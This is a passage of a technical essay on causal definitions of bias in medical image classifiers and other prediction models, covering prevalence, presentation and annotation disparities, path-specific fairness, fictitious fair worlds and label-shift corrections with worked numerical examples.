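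Jones and Glocker later asked only for the best possible performance in the unbiased population. This standard is more sensible, since even a model with exactly the right probabilities will misclassify some patients. They also argue that the reframing resolves a confusion about fairness. Some researchers judge fairness by how well a model does for each group on data like its training data, others by how well it does after a known spurious correlation disappears, and others by whether a particular rate is equal across groups. These goals often conflict because each assumes something different about the bias.

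### When a dataset counts as unbiased

The proposal begins with a test for datasets, which relies on the split of a scan into disease features $X_Z$ and group features $X_A$. A dataset meets the "no-bias" criterion if

$$Y \perp X_A \mid X_Z, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P(y \mid x_Z, x_A) = P(y \mid x_Z)$$

among the people who got into it. In words, once the disease features are known, the group features don't help to predict the label. Group features need not belong to the patient's body. If the groups are hospitals with different scanners, the marks that each scanner leaves on an image count too.

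The simplest diagram that passes has $A \to X_A$, $Z \to X_Z$ and $Z \to Y$, and nothing connecting $A$ to the rest. Adding an arrow from $A$ to any of the other three variables breaks the criterion:

- **Prevalence disparity** ($A \to Z$). The path $X_A \leftarrow A \to Z \to Y$ stays open when $X_Z$ is known, because the scan is imperfect evidence of disease and the patient's group shifts the odds.
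- **Presentation disparity** ($A \to X_Z$). On the path $X_A \leftarrow A \to X_Z \leftarrow Z \to Y$, the disease features are a collider, and conditioning on them opens the path.
- **Annotation disparity** ($A \to Y$). The path $X_A \leftarrow A \to Y$ doesn't pass through the disease features at all, so they cannot block it.

Presentation disparities are the least intuitive. Suppose half of each group is ill and every label is correct. A dense patch appears in 80% of ill and 20% of healthy people in group 0, but in 60% of ill and 40% of healthy people in group 1. A patient with the patch then has an 80% chance of disease in group 0 and a 60% chance in group 1, so a model needs information about the patient's group to predict the risk correctly.

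The same disparities can arise without a direct arrow, because of who ends up in the data. Suppose 10% of each group has a disease, and everyone in group 0 attends the clinic. In group 1, all the ill people attend, but only half of the healthy ones do. The disease then appears in about 18% of group 1's records, although it is equally common in both groups.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses a similar classification, with "label shift" across subgroups in place of prevalence disparity. It adds a parallel set of categories for problems where the inputs cause the outcome, as income might cause loan repayment. In these problems, the groups can differ in their inputs, in how the inputs lead to the outcome, or in both.

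### Which pathways are unfair

A dataset that fails the criterion can still be suitable to learn from. Jones and colleagues give a fair and an unfair medical example of each disparity, and say that observational data alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

| Disparity | Example they consider fair | Example they consider unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and a model predicts patient outcomes from brain scans | Access to a dermatology clinic varies with race, which distorts how common a disease looks in the records |
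| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density | Local referral policies send patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease |
| Annotation | Doctors consider a patient's age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases on CT scans | A language model extracts X-ray labels from radiology reports and reads English better than Spanish |

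In the Alzheimer's example, a model that ignored signs of age would lose real information about risk. In the last unfair example, an image classifier is not given the reports, but it can learn to recognise the scanners used in Spanish-speaking areas and reproduce the associated errors. The osteoporosis example is fair only if the hospitals using the model diagnose by the same rules as the hospitals that supplied the data.

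As a rough guide, they suggest imagining an unbiased deployment setting and asking whether the pathway would still exist there. They also suggest checking whether a known biological mechanism explains the disparity, and whether a medical ethicist would think it appropriate to use the sensitive information. The answers to these questions can differ. Suppose group 1 lives beside a polluting factory and has more lung disease as a result. The disparity doesn't come from a biological difference between the groups, and its cause may well be unjust, but the patients really are ill, so a diagnostic model should keep this pathway. For diagnosis, the question is whether a pathway misrepresents who is ill, which is narrower than whether the pathway is just.

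The unbiased population can therefore fail the no-bias criterion. The right target for the Alzheimer's model still contains $A \to Z$, so group features still help to predict the label. The criterion requires statistical independence, whereas the population is unbiased in the sense that it has no unfair pathways. These two meanings of "unbiased" are sure to agree only when every pathway from group to label is unfair.

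Jones and colleagues interpret the group fairness metrics in the same way. Equal true positive rates, measured on the existing labels, make sense if the target is just like the source. Demographic parity makes sense if the groups in the target no longer differ in how often they have the condition. When the metrics conflict, it may only be because they suit different targets.

### Each removal as a selection node

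A selection node can disable an arrow in the target, so a selection diagram can represent each removal.

| What the target removes | Selection node | What may differ in the target |
|---|---|---|
| $A \to Z$ | $S \to Z$ | How common the condition is in each group |
| $A \to X_Z$ | $S \to X_Z$ | How the condition looks on a scan |
| $A \to Y$ | $S \to Y$ | How people assign labels |
| The group's influence on who enters the data | $S \to I$ | Who is in the dataset |

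The last row extends Pearl and Bareinboim's original theory, which left sampling differences aside. Everyone in a dataset has $I=1$, so if illness affects who gets in, the path $S \to I \leftarrow Z$ is open. A change in the entry rules then looks like a change in prevalence.

A problem with several unfair pathways needs several separate nodes, so that one mechanism can be changed at a time. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) uses separate nodes to compare the real world with the world as a language model represents it. One node covers the mechanism behind group membership and background variables, another the intermediate variables, and a third the outcome. Plečko replaces the real outcome mechanism with the language model's, then the intermediate one, then the background one, and measures how much each swap changes the effect of race or sex. A clinic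 could use the same method to find out how much of a gap comes from labelling and how much from access to care.

Jones and colleagues concede that each of their examples contains only one pathway between group and diagnosis, while a real dataset may contain both fair and unfair pathways. They knew of no image-analysis method that could handle both kinds at once.

### Path-specific fairness and fictitious worlds

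The idea of removing selected pathways predates its use in medical imaging. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute on an outcome along disallowed causal paths. They draw on a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether an employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

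Let $M$ be a job applicant's qualifications and $Y$ the hiring decision. Write $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the decision if the employer treated the applicant as a member of group $a$, while the qualifications stayed as they would be for group $a'$. The direct effect of group membership is then

$$E[Y(1, M(0))] - E[Y(0, M(0))]$$

The same rule applies with more variables. A **path-specific effect** compares outcomes when $A$ changes along the chosen paths but keeps its old value along all others.

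Comparing hiring rates can hide the effect of a criminal conviction. In a hypothetical group of job applicants, an employer hires 5.95% of those with a conviction and 5.15% of those without, so convictions seem to make little difference. But the employer prefers men, and men have nearly all the convictions. If convictions had been assigned at random, the employer would have hired 3.5% of applicants with a conviction and 12.5% of those without.

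The diagram doesn't show which paths are unacceptable. Nabi and Shpitser describe a construction firm that gives applicants a strength test. They accept an effect of gender on hiring through the test result, but object to a direct effect and to an effect through the number of children a person has. If the firm were hiring accountants, the path through the strength test would be unacceptable too.

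They then define a "fair world" as the distribution closest to the observed one in which the unfair effect is absent or small:

$$p^* = \arg\min_q D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_l \le \text{PSE}(q) \le \epsilon_u$$

Here $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, PSE is the unfair path-specific effect, and the two $\epsilon$ values set how much of it to tolerate. They applied a version of this to the COMPAS data, records of Florida defendants whom courts had scored for risk of reoffending. Counting the path through prior convictions as fair, they estimated that being African-American instead of white multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Constraining that figure to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered the model's accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Both accuracies come from the observed records, so they don't measure how well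 either model would do in the fair world. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) extended the approach from predictions to decisions, with child welfare as its example.

This method averages over the variables on unfair paths, so it discards the information they carry about an individual. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct those variables instead. If prejudiced managers take ten points off women's performance ratings, a woman who received 65 gets a corrected rating of 75, which still reflects how she compares with other women. Formally, they set $A$ to a baseline group along the unfair links only. Fair links stay unchanged, such as the link from sex to department choice in the Berkeley graduate admissions case, where women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

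If every path is unfair, the requirement becomes counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out. A decision about a person must then be the same as it would have been if they had belonged to another group.

*What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) also removes every path, but in a different way. In its "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, people keep their actual group, but the protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. The paper argues against removing only some paths because many current laws don't distinguish between them, though it accepts that norms may change.

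To approximate this world, they "warp" the data. For example, a non-White defendant whose number of prior offences is at the 5th percentile for non-White people of the same age gets the number at the 5th percentile for White people of that age. In an illustration on the COMPAS data, this reduced one 63-year-old man's prior offences from 23 to 15, and his predicted risk of reoffending fell from 0.83 to 0.30. Predictions for non-White defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, but rose for 24% of them.

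Bothmann and colleagues consider decisions about how to treat people, such as defendants awaiting trial. Their world would be a poor target for medical diagnosis, because a world in which age had no effect on Alzheimer's disease would not help a doctor read a brain scan.

### What replaces a deleted pathway

Deleting an arrow leaves a gap. In the clinic's program the line that writes the label depended on the group, and at least two new lines would remove that dependence:

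- $Y := Z$ for everyone;
- $Y := 0$ if $U_3 = 1$, and otherwise $Y := Z$, for everyone.

In the first, group 1 gets the careful diagnosis that group 0 already had, while in the second, both groups get the careless one. Both have the same diagram and meet the no-bias criterion, but among patients with the faint shadow, 60% of each group would be recorded as ill in the first and 45% in the second. The clinic avoids this ambiguity because its follow-up test makes $Y$ equal to $Z$.

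Requiring correct labels determines the labelling policy but not the prevalence. Suppose that in a dermatology archive, 20% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have a malignant lesion, and that the difference comes entirely from unequal access to the clinic. An irregular border appears on 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones.

| Prevalence in the unbiased population | Chance that a lesion with an irregular border is malignant |
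|---|---|
| 20%, as in group 0 | 50% |
| 30%, halfway between | 63% |
| 40%, as in group 1 | 73% |

All of these populations treat the groups alike, but each needs a different model. With presentation disparities, there is also more than one unbiased population to choose from. In the ultrasound example, scanning everybody early or scanning everybody late would remove the pathway, but the disease would look different on early scans than on late ones.

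The older methods all contain a rule for filling the gap, though it can be easy to miss. Nabi and Shpitser take the nearest distribution without the unfair effect. Chiappa and Gillam use a baseline group, which someone has to choose. Warping maps one group onto the other, and Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) note in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that either direction eliminates the effect of group membership.

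The direction of the mapping matters a great deal to applicants. Leininger and colleagues used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Leaving aside differences in age and gender, mapping Black applicants onto the White distribution would put both approval rates near 68%, while mapping White applicants onto the Black distribution would put both near 49%.

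To check their warped data, they trained models on the original records under increasing pressure to give both groups the same average prediction. Performance on the warped data improved as the pressure increased, which is good evidence that warping had removed the group difference. But this doesn't support 68% over 49%, because a world with equal outcomes at either level should pass the check. In their results for the mortgage data, the entry for the true FiND world is "unknown".

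If the target population exists, an analyst can use data from it to estimate some of what is missing. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers the case where prevalence changes by a different amount in each group but the condition still produces the same features. It estimates each group's new prevalence from unlabelled data, which a hypothetical population can't provide. In the dermatology example, if 44% of a group's lesions have an irregular border, the prevalence $\pi$ must satisfy $0.8\pi + 0.2(1-\pi) = 0.44$, so it is 40%.

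### The no-fair-lunch argument

Even with a fully specified target, one has to know how the archive differs from it. Jones and colleagues argue that this can't be learned from the archive itself. They call this "no fair lunch", after the no-free-lunch theorems, which they cite for the point that no model performs perfectly in every possible deployment setting. They then argue that one can always construct opposing causal models that fit the same training data, and that the same prediction model is appropriate under one and inappropriate under the other.

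The clinic's faint shadow, with its recorded rates of 60% in group 0 and 45% in group 1, shows how this works.

| Per 100 group 1 patients with the shadow | Group 1 has lower risk | A quarter of group 1's cases go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as ill | 45 | 45 |
| Actually ill | 45 | 60 |
| Ordinary training's score of 0.45 | Correct | Too low |
| A "corrected" score of 0.60 | Too high | Correct |

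Ordinary training uses only the first row, which is the same in both columns. Its score is right in only one of the two worlds, and so is the correction. With a cut-off of one half, correcting the scores in the lower-risk world would label all 100 patients ill, although 55 are healthy.

A richer archive helps a little in telling missed diagnoses from a real difference between the groups. Suppose a second, much clearer sign on the scan means a 96% chance of disease in group 0. If doctors miss a quarter of group 1's cases whatever the scan looks like, the records will list 72% of group 1 patients with this sign as ill. If the disease is just rarer in group 1 and looks the same on scans in both groups, Bayes' rule gives about 93%. A recorded rate of 72% would therefore rule out the simplest explanation that doesn't involve missed diagnoses.

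But it would fit another one, in which a harmless condition that is common in group 1 produces the same signs. An archive showing 93% would also fit a less innocent story, in which doctors miss a quarter of the faint cases and about 3% of the clear ones. We can construct an innocent explanation for any archive by assuming that every label is true and letting group membership affect the disease and the scans in whatever way fits the records. Only assumptions or evidence from outside the archive can exclude such an explanation.

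Such evidence may be easy to collect. The two columns of the table differ in how many of the 55 group 1 patients recorded as healthy are actually ill. None are ill in the lower-risk world, and 15 (27%) are ill in the other. Retesting a modest sample of these patients would show which world is the real one.

Algorithms that learn causal diagrams from data might seem to offer a way out. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three standard ones on the Adult dataset, which researchers commonly use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The algorithms had the same variables and people to work with, and they disagreed:

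- The PC algorithm found a direct arrow from sex to income, and several indirect paths through variables such as marital status and working hours.
- Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) produced a much sparser diagram. It kept a direct path from sex to income and had no directed path from race to income.
- Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which allows for hidden common causes, left most directions undecided. Out of race, sex, age and marital status, only marital status had a fully directed path to income.

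Zanna and colleagues say the GES result shows only that this procedure found no path from race to income among these variables. An auditor who used GES alone might go much further and report that race doesn't affect income. The dataset doesn't record inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so neither can appear in any of the diagrams.

The disagreement affects what counts as the target. Nabi and Shpitser, who used the same dataset and drew the diagram by hand, set out to remove the direct effect of sex on income and the effect through marital status. PC's diagram includes a path from sex to income through marital status. FCI's diagram has no fully directed path from sex to income, so there would be no definite effect to remove.

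### Disputes over the target

Two people can agree on every arrow in a diagram and still disagree about which ones to delete. *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fictional mortgage applicant, Amina. A bank's model estimates her chance of repaying at 30%, while a model of a world without gender discrimination estimates it at 97%. The bank could argue that part of the gap comes from her choice of career, which it considers a legitimate reason to expect a higher risk. The paper's method divides the gap among the pathways, so Amina and the bank can at least see how much of it comes from the disputed pathway.

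One objection is that this makes the unbiased population a matter of opinion. Jones and colleagues reply that every method for reducing bias, and every metric for measuring it, already assumes an answer about which pathways to keep, and that a diagram makes the assumption explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers a method with no stated target, but it leaves open who should choose. Their rough guide can't settle that either, because it asks people to imagine an "unbiased" setting, which already requires the judgement the guide is meant to help with. For example, if the clinic's old doctors ran the screening programme, they would go on missing cases, and nobody would call the pathway fair just because it persisted.

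Zanna and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the diagram from disagreement about values. Better data may reduce the uncertainty, but not necessarily the disagreement. They want analysts to document the causal assumptions, and they want domain experts, lawyers and the people affected to have a say in which pathways are permissible. The clinic's problem is almost entirely factual, since nobody defends the missed diagnoses. Amina's is mostly about values, and a dispute like hers is not a reason to doubt the clinic's target.

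Another objection is that group membership may not be a cause. Nobody can assign a person a race and observe the effects, and it isn't clear what would stay the same about someone whose race had been different from birth. If group membership isn't a cause, the arrows from $A$ may have no definite meaning.

Removing a pathway doesn't require changing anybody's group. The clinic's target changes how doctors write labels without changing the patients, and people in the FiND world also keep their group. Researchers can study direct discrimination this way in experiments. Nabi and Shpitser cite studies that sent out identical résumés under white-sounding and African-American-sounding names, which changed only what the employer perceived about the applicant. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) describes the formal counterpart, an intervention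 that acts on a variable only for one outgoing path.

This works well for $A \to Y$, where the arrow stands for something a doctor or employer does, but less well for an arrow from race to disease, which may stand for income, housing, diet and past medical care all at once. The remedy is to draw those variables separately and state which of them change in the target, though the archive may not include them.

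The last objection is that the target may never exist. Nabi and Shpitser noted that a model may belong to the fair world while new cases still come from the unfair one. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) raises the same problem for job applicants. If prejudiced managers still write the performance ratings, the women who apply next year will have ratings that are ten points too low, and a model built for fair ratings will underestimate them. Knowing $P^*(y \mid x)$ is then not enough, because the available $x$ comes from $P$. The user also needs a way to translate each new case, such as warping or Chiappa and Gillam's correction, and *Privilege Scores* warns that warping may fail if the diagram it relies on is wrong. The clinic avoids this problem because its unfair pathway affects only the labels, so the scans are the same in both populations.

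Nabi and Shpitser defend imaginary targets by pointing out that causal inference always deals in hypothetical worlds. A researcher who estimates a drug's effect from hospital records is describing a randomised trial that nobody ran. The comparison holds mathematically, but somebody could usually run the drug trial and check the answer. A health service could also check the models in Jones and colleagues' medical examples of unfairness. It could scan every patient at the same stage, have radiologists relabel the Spanish reports, or invite a random sample of the public to a skin clinic, and then measure how well the model did. Nobody can collect mortgage applications from a Wisconsin where race never made a difference, so a claim about how a model would perform there depends entirely on the diagram and on the rule chosen to replace the parts deleted from it.

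## When ordinary training is right and when it misleads

Ordinary training learns $P(y \mid x)$ from the archive, so the model suits the unbiased target population if that population's $P^*(y \mid x)$ is the same. We can work out what happens under each disparity by imagining a sign on a scan.

The sign appears in 80% of people who are ill and 10% of people who are healthy. In the target population, a quarter of each group is ill and every label is correct. Out of 1,000 people there, 200 of the 250 who are ill have the sign, as do 75 of the 750 who are healthy. Someone with the sign therefore has a 200 in 275 chance of being ill, or 73%. Someone without it has a 50 in 725 chance, or 6.9%.

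Now suppose that the archive differs from the target in one respect for one group. If the archive is unlimited and the scans also reveal the patient's group, ordinary training learns that group's recorded rates exactly:

| What is different about the group in the archive | Score with the sign | Score without it | What would restore the target values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 6.9% | No change |
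| 40% of its members are ill | 84% | 12.9% | Halve the odds |
| 10% of its members are ill | 47% | 2.4% | Triple the odds |
| Only 50% of its ill members have the sign | 62.5% | 15.6% | Multiply the odds by 1.6 with the sign and by 0.4 without it |
| Doctors record a quarter of its ill members as healthy | 54.5% | 5.2% | Divide the probability by 0.75 |

Whether an error matters depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, only the group with 10% prevalence gets a wrong answer, because its score of 47% falls on the wrong side. If the clinic instead refers everyone whose risk is above 10%, that group's answers are right, but the scores of 12.9% and 15.6% lead to needless referrals.

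### When every pathway is fair

If the target keeps every pathway, the archive's $P(y \mid x)$ is what the user needs. Suppose the disease really is more common in one group, at 40% against 10%, and will remain so. Then 84% and 47% are the correct scores, and replacing both with 73% would underestimate the risk in one group and overestimate it in the other. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary training when all pathways are fair. Such training aims at the right distribution, but a model may still estimate it poorly, for instance because its training data include few patients from one group.

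The right aim may also require an extra input. Suppose group membership can't be inferred from the scans, and the archive contains 1,000 people from each group. Of the 550 people with the sign, 400 are ill, so the model gives all of them a score of 73%. Adding each patient's group as an input would let the model give those people a score of 84% in one group and 47% in the other.

Pfohl and colleagues show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that, in general, adding group membership should improve the best possible predictor whenever it adds information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. In their simulations, it helped in every setting except where the group was irrelevant given the other inputs or where those inputs already revealed it. In data from a large US census survey, adding race and ethnicity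 improved predictions, for nearly every group, of who had public health insurance, but it did much less for predictions of who earned over $50,000.

A model can be right in this sense and still have unequal error rates. If the sign appears in 80% of ill people in one group and 50% in the other, for biological reasons, a model with a cut-off at one half will detect 80% of cases in the first group and 50% in the second. With this sign alone, the model can't detect more cases in the second group without raising more false alarms. Pfohl and colleagues found that the best possible predictor did not guarantee equal performance across groups in any setting they analysed. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a gap alone that the training went wrong.

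### Unfair prevalence

Suppose instead that the difference between 40% and 10% comes from unequal access to the clinic, and that the target has 25% in both groups. The scores of 84% and 47% are now wrong, but they are easy to correct. Let $\pi_a$ be the prevalence in group $a$ in the archive, and $\pi^*$ the prevalence in the target. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

$$\frac{P(\text{ill} \mid x, a)}{P(\text{healthy} \mid x, a)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{ill})}{P(x \mid \text{healthy})} \times \frac{\pi_a}{1-\pi_a}$$

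The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the scan points to disease. For the sign it is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The same equation holds in the target with $\pi^*$ in place of $\pi_a$. If the disease looks the same in both populations, the likelihood ratio is the same too, and dividing one equation by the other removes it:

$$\frac{P^*(\text{ill} \mid x)}{P^*(\text{healthy} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{ill} \mid x, a)}{P(\text{healthy} \mid x, a)} \times \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_a/(1-\pi_a)}$$

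The correction multiplies the model's odds by the target's prior odds divided by the archive's. In the low-prevalence group, the prior odds are 1 to 9 in the archive and 1 to 3 in the target, so the factor is 3. A score of 47% means odds of 8 to 9, and tripling them gives 8 to 3, or 73%. In the other group, the prior odds are 2 to 3 in the archive and 1 to 3 in the target, so the factor is one half and 84% also becomes 73%.

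The correction factor is the same for every patient in a group, so it cannot change their order within the group. If the clinic followed up the highest-scoring tenth of each group, it would choose the same people with or without the correction. But the correction can change the order when the clinic ranks all its patients in one list. Uncorrected scores use the archive's prior odds, which are six times higher in one group than in the other, so a patient from the low-prevalence group needs evidence six times as strong to get the same score.

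A clinic can change the cut-offs instead of correcting the scores. A cut-off of 50% true risk corresponds to an uncorrected score of 25% in the low-prevalence group and 67% in the other.

All of this assumes that the scores reflect each group's own prevalence. If the scan reveals nothing about the group, the blended score of 73%, which was wrong in the fair case, is correct in this one, since the archive as a whole has 25% prevalence. Real scans often fall between these two cases, where a single factor per group is not exact. The alternative is to give each training example from group $a$ with label $y$ the weight $P^*(y)/P(y \mid a)$, which is 2.5 for ill people and 0.83 for healthy people in the low-prevalence group. These weights make the condition equally common in both groups before training starts, however much the scans reveal about the group.

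Jones and colleagues suggest that an unfair prevalence disparity may disappear with unlimited data or with targeted data collection. More data from the same clinic would not help here, because even an unlimited archive would give 84% and 47%. Targeted collection would help by changing who enters the archive.

#### What the correction needs from the target

The correction needs only one number from the target, its prevalence. As *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out, class weights require target labels but no target inputs, so the clinic could take the figure from a health survey without seeing any new scans. The figure doesn't have to be exact, since a prevalence of 20% or 30% instead of 25% would give a corrected score of 67% or 77%.

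If no survey exists, unlabelled scans can be used to estimate how common the disease is now. The simplest method, averaging the old model's scores, gives too low a figure when the disease has become more common. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model that returns a positive result for about 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. The true January figure is probably higher still, because the model still scores ambiguous scans as if pneumonia were rare.

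Their solution is the calculation from the dermatology example, with a classifier's positive results in place of irregular borders and its error rates measured on labelled source data. They prove that the estimate converges on the truth as both samples grow, provided that three conditions hold:

- the condition produces the same features in both populations;
- the training data include every class that occurs in the target;
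- the table of the classifier's errors is invertible, which for a yes-or-no classifier means that it flags ill and healthy people at different rates.

The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated. An older method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between correcting the scores and averaging them. In our example, it starts from the low-prevalence group's 10%, and the successive averages are 14.7%, 18.6% and 21.3%, approaching 25%. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, note that this method has generally beaten the error-table approach in experiments, but that it needs every probability from the classifier to be calibrated. They propose a variant that relies mainly on each case's most probable label, and report better results with it on two standard sets of small images.

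#### How well the correction works

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the idea on 30 medical image classification tasks. They developed each model on one mix of classes and sampled test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration worsened as the test mix moved further from the development mix. Rescaling the scores with a single parameter, a popular way to calibrate neural networks, did not solve the problem. Reweighting by the new prevalences and adding an offset for each class solved it, and reduced the average penalty for the models' decisions by 25% compared with no recalibration. The results held when the prevalences used were slightly wrong. Cut-offs tuned on the development data did not transfer to the new class mixes.

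These results strongly support the arithmetic, but Godau and colleagues created the shift by resampling, which guarantees that the disease looks the same before and after. Few people seem to make the correction in practice. Godau's team found that only one of 53 research works using any of the same data explicitly mentioned recalibration.

*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to a publicly released model that uses electrocardiograms to estimate a patient's probability of having each of eleven heart conditions, and of having at least one of them. At a new hospital, the model's average scores for the individual conditions ranged from 28% to 42%, while the conditions affected between 0.6% and 22.4% of patients. The scores were also far too high on the model's own test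 data, so the move to a new hospital did not cause the overestimates.

Otabor and colleagues multiplied each score's odds by the condition's prior odds in the training data, which is the correction described above for a model that treats each condition as equally likely to be present or absent. On the model's own test data, the average gap between predicted and observed frequency fell from 25 percentage points to 1.4. At the new hospital, by their figures, it fell from about 27 points to about 2. The correction did not change the ranking of patients.

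The exception was fluid around the heart, which was about half as common at the new hospital as in the original data. For this condition, the corrected scores were still slightly less accurate than giving every patient the hospital's base rate, while recalibration on local diagnoses was slightly more accurate. This is expected, because the formula's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the prevalence entered into it.

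The more serious risk is that the likelihood ratio has changed too. *Comparison of Bayesian approaches for developing prediction models in rare disease* applied the same kind of offset to a model for a rare inherited form of diabetes. The method estimated probabilities well in both of the study's scenarios, but it could do badly when patients' characteristics were distributed differently than in the training data. One earlier comparison ranked the method best and another ranked it worst, and the study suggests that the method's assumption that these distributions match may be the reason.

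The direction of causation also matters. If income affects loan repayment and one group repays less often only because it earns less, the archive's probability of repayment at each income is already right, so adjusting it for the group's lower repayment rate would introduce an error. Godau and colleagues therefore tell users to verify that the condition causes the image before they apply the method.

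### Unfair presentation

Now suppose prevalence is 25% everywhere, but only half of the ill people in one group have the sign, because the local clinics scan them at a different stage of the disease. In the target, everyone is scanned at the same stage, and 80% of ill people have the sign. Out of 1,000 people from this group in the archive, 125 ill and 75 healthy people have the sign, and 125 ill and 675 healthy people don't. Ordinary training therefore learns that the probability of illness is 125/200 = 62.5% with the sign and 125/800 = 15.6% without it.

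The two errors go in opposite directions. The sign is better evidence of disease in the target than it was in the archive, and its absence is more reassuring. No change to the group's prior odds can raise one score and lower the other. The factor that would correct the odds is

$$\frac{P^*(x \mid \text{ill})}{P(x \mid \text{ill})}$$

which is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a scan with the sign and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a scan without it. For a real image, the factor would depend on every feature that differs between early and late disease.

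A model's ranking can also be wrong. Suppose late scans show a large lump in 60% of ill people and a faint texture in 20%, early scans show the lump in 20% and the texture in 60%, and each sign appears in 5% of healthy people. A model trained on late scans ranks the lump as much more worrying than the texture, even though the texture is the stronger evidence of illness on early scans.

To find the factor, the clinic has to know what the disease looks like under the new policy, which normally means collecting scans of people with confirmed diagnoses. Jones and colleagues doubt there is any general remedy apart from better data. The problem is easier if the other group already has its scans at the right stage and the disease otherwise looks the same in both groups, because a model trained on that group alone would then suit everyone.

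Unlabelled scans can help only if the clinic knows what kind of change has occurred. In the target, 27.5% of people have the sign, compared with 20% of this group in the archive. If the clinic knows that the prevalence is still 25% and that healthy people look the same as before, it can work out that 80% of ill people must now have the sign. But a clinic that blamed the increase on prevalence would solve $0.5\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.275$ and conclude that 44% of people are ill. Its "corrected" scores would then be worse than the original ones:

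| | With the sign | Without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.5% | 15.6% |
| After a mistaken prevalence correction | 80% | 30% |
| Target | 73% | 6.9% |

*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* presents an automatic method for handling scanner changes that has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that prevalence has stayed roughly the same. The paper warns against automatic recalibration when too little is known about the cause of the shift. The assumption is reasonable for screening programmes that serve similar populations, where prevalence is usually known.

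### Unfair annotation

In the clinic example, missed diagnoses turn a true risk of $p$ in group 1 into a recorded risk of $0.75p$. With a cut-off at one half, the model therefore flags patients in that group only if their true risk is above 67%. A patient with the sign has a true risk of 73%, so the model still correctly flags them.

This calculation assumes that the scans reveal the group. Jones and Glocker express the general case as a weighted average of what the model would learn for each group separately:

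$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(y \mid x, a)\,P(a \mid x)$$

If a scan of this kind comes from group 1 with probability $s$, the recorded risk is $(1-s)p + s(0.75p) = (1 - 0.25s)p$. If the two groups are the same size and cannot be told apart from the scans, $s$ is one half and the recorded risk is $0.875p$. The model then flags scans whose true risk is above 57%.

The threshold is lower for group 1 than before, but it now applies to group 0 too. Suppose each group has equal numbers of patients at every level of risk between 50% and 67%. When the scans reveal the group, the model misses everyone in that range in group 1 and nobody in group 0, or half overall. When they don't, it misses 43% in each group. Hiding the group spreads the harm across both groups and reduces it slightly, but the labels are still wrong.

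If doctors miss a fraction $m$ of cases in group 1 and the scans reveal a patient's group, the model flags patients in group 1 only when their true risk exceeds $0.5/(1-m)$. Once $m$ reaches one half, it never flags anyone in that group, however obvious the disease.

#### Why the clinic needs new labels or a known error rate

An unfair prevalence disparity shows up in the target's unlabelled scans because the mix of scans changes. When only the labelling changes, the scans have the same distribution in both populations, so collecting more of them doesn't help. The method of Lipton and colleagues can also detect changes in prevalence, since under their assumptions the prevalence has changed if and only if the frequency of positive predictions has. In the clinic's case that frequency stays the same, so the method detects no change.

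The clinic might know from a survey that 25% of group 1 is ill and notice that the archive records only 18.75%. If it treated this gap as a prevalence disparity, it would multiply the group's odds by 1.44. The score for someone with the sign would rise from 54.5% to 63%, still well below the correct 73%, while the score for someone without it would rise from 5.2% to 7.3%, above the correct 6.9%. The correction fails because some of the scans labeled "healthy" in the archive come from ill people.

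A known error rate solves the problem. Suppose doctors record a fraction $\beta$ of ill people as healthy and a fraction $\alpha$ of healthy people as ill, whatever the scan shows. The recorded risk $r$ is then $\alpha(1-p) + (1-\beta)p$, and rearranging gives

$$p = \frac{r - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1/4$, this means dividing by 0.75. The clinic could estimate both rates by retesting a random sample of people from each group, without relabelling the whole archive.

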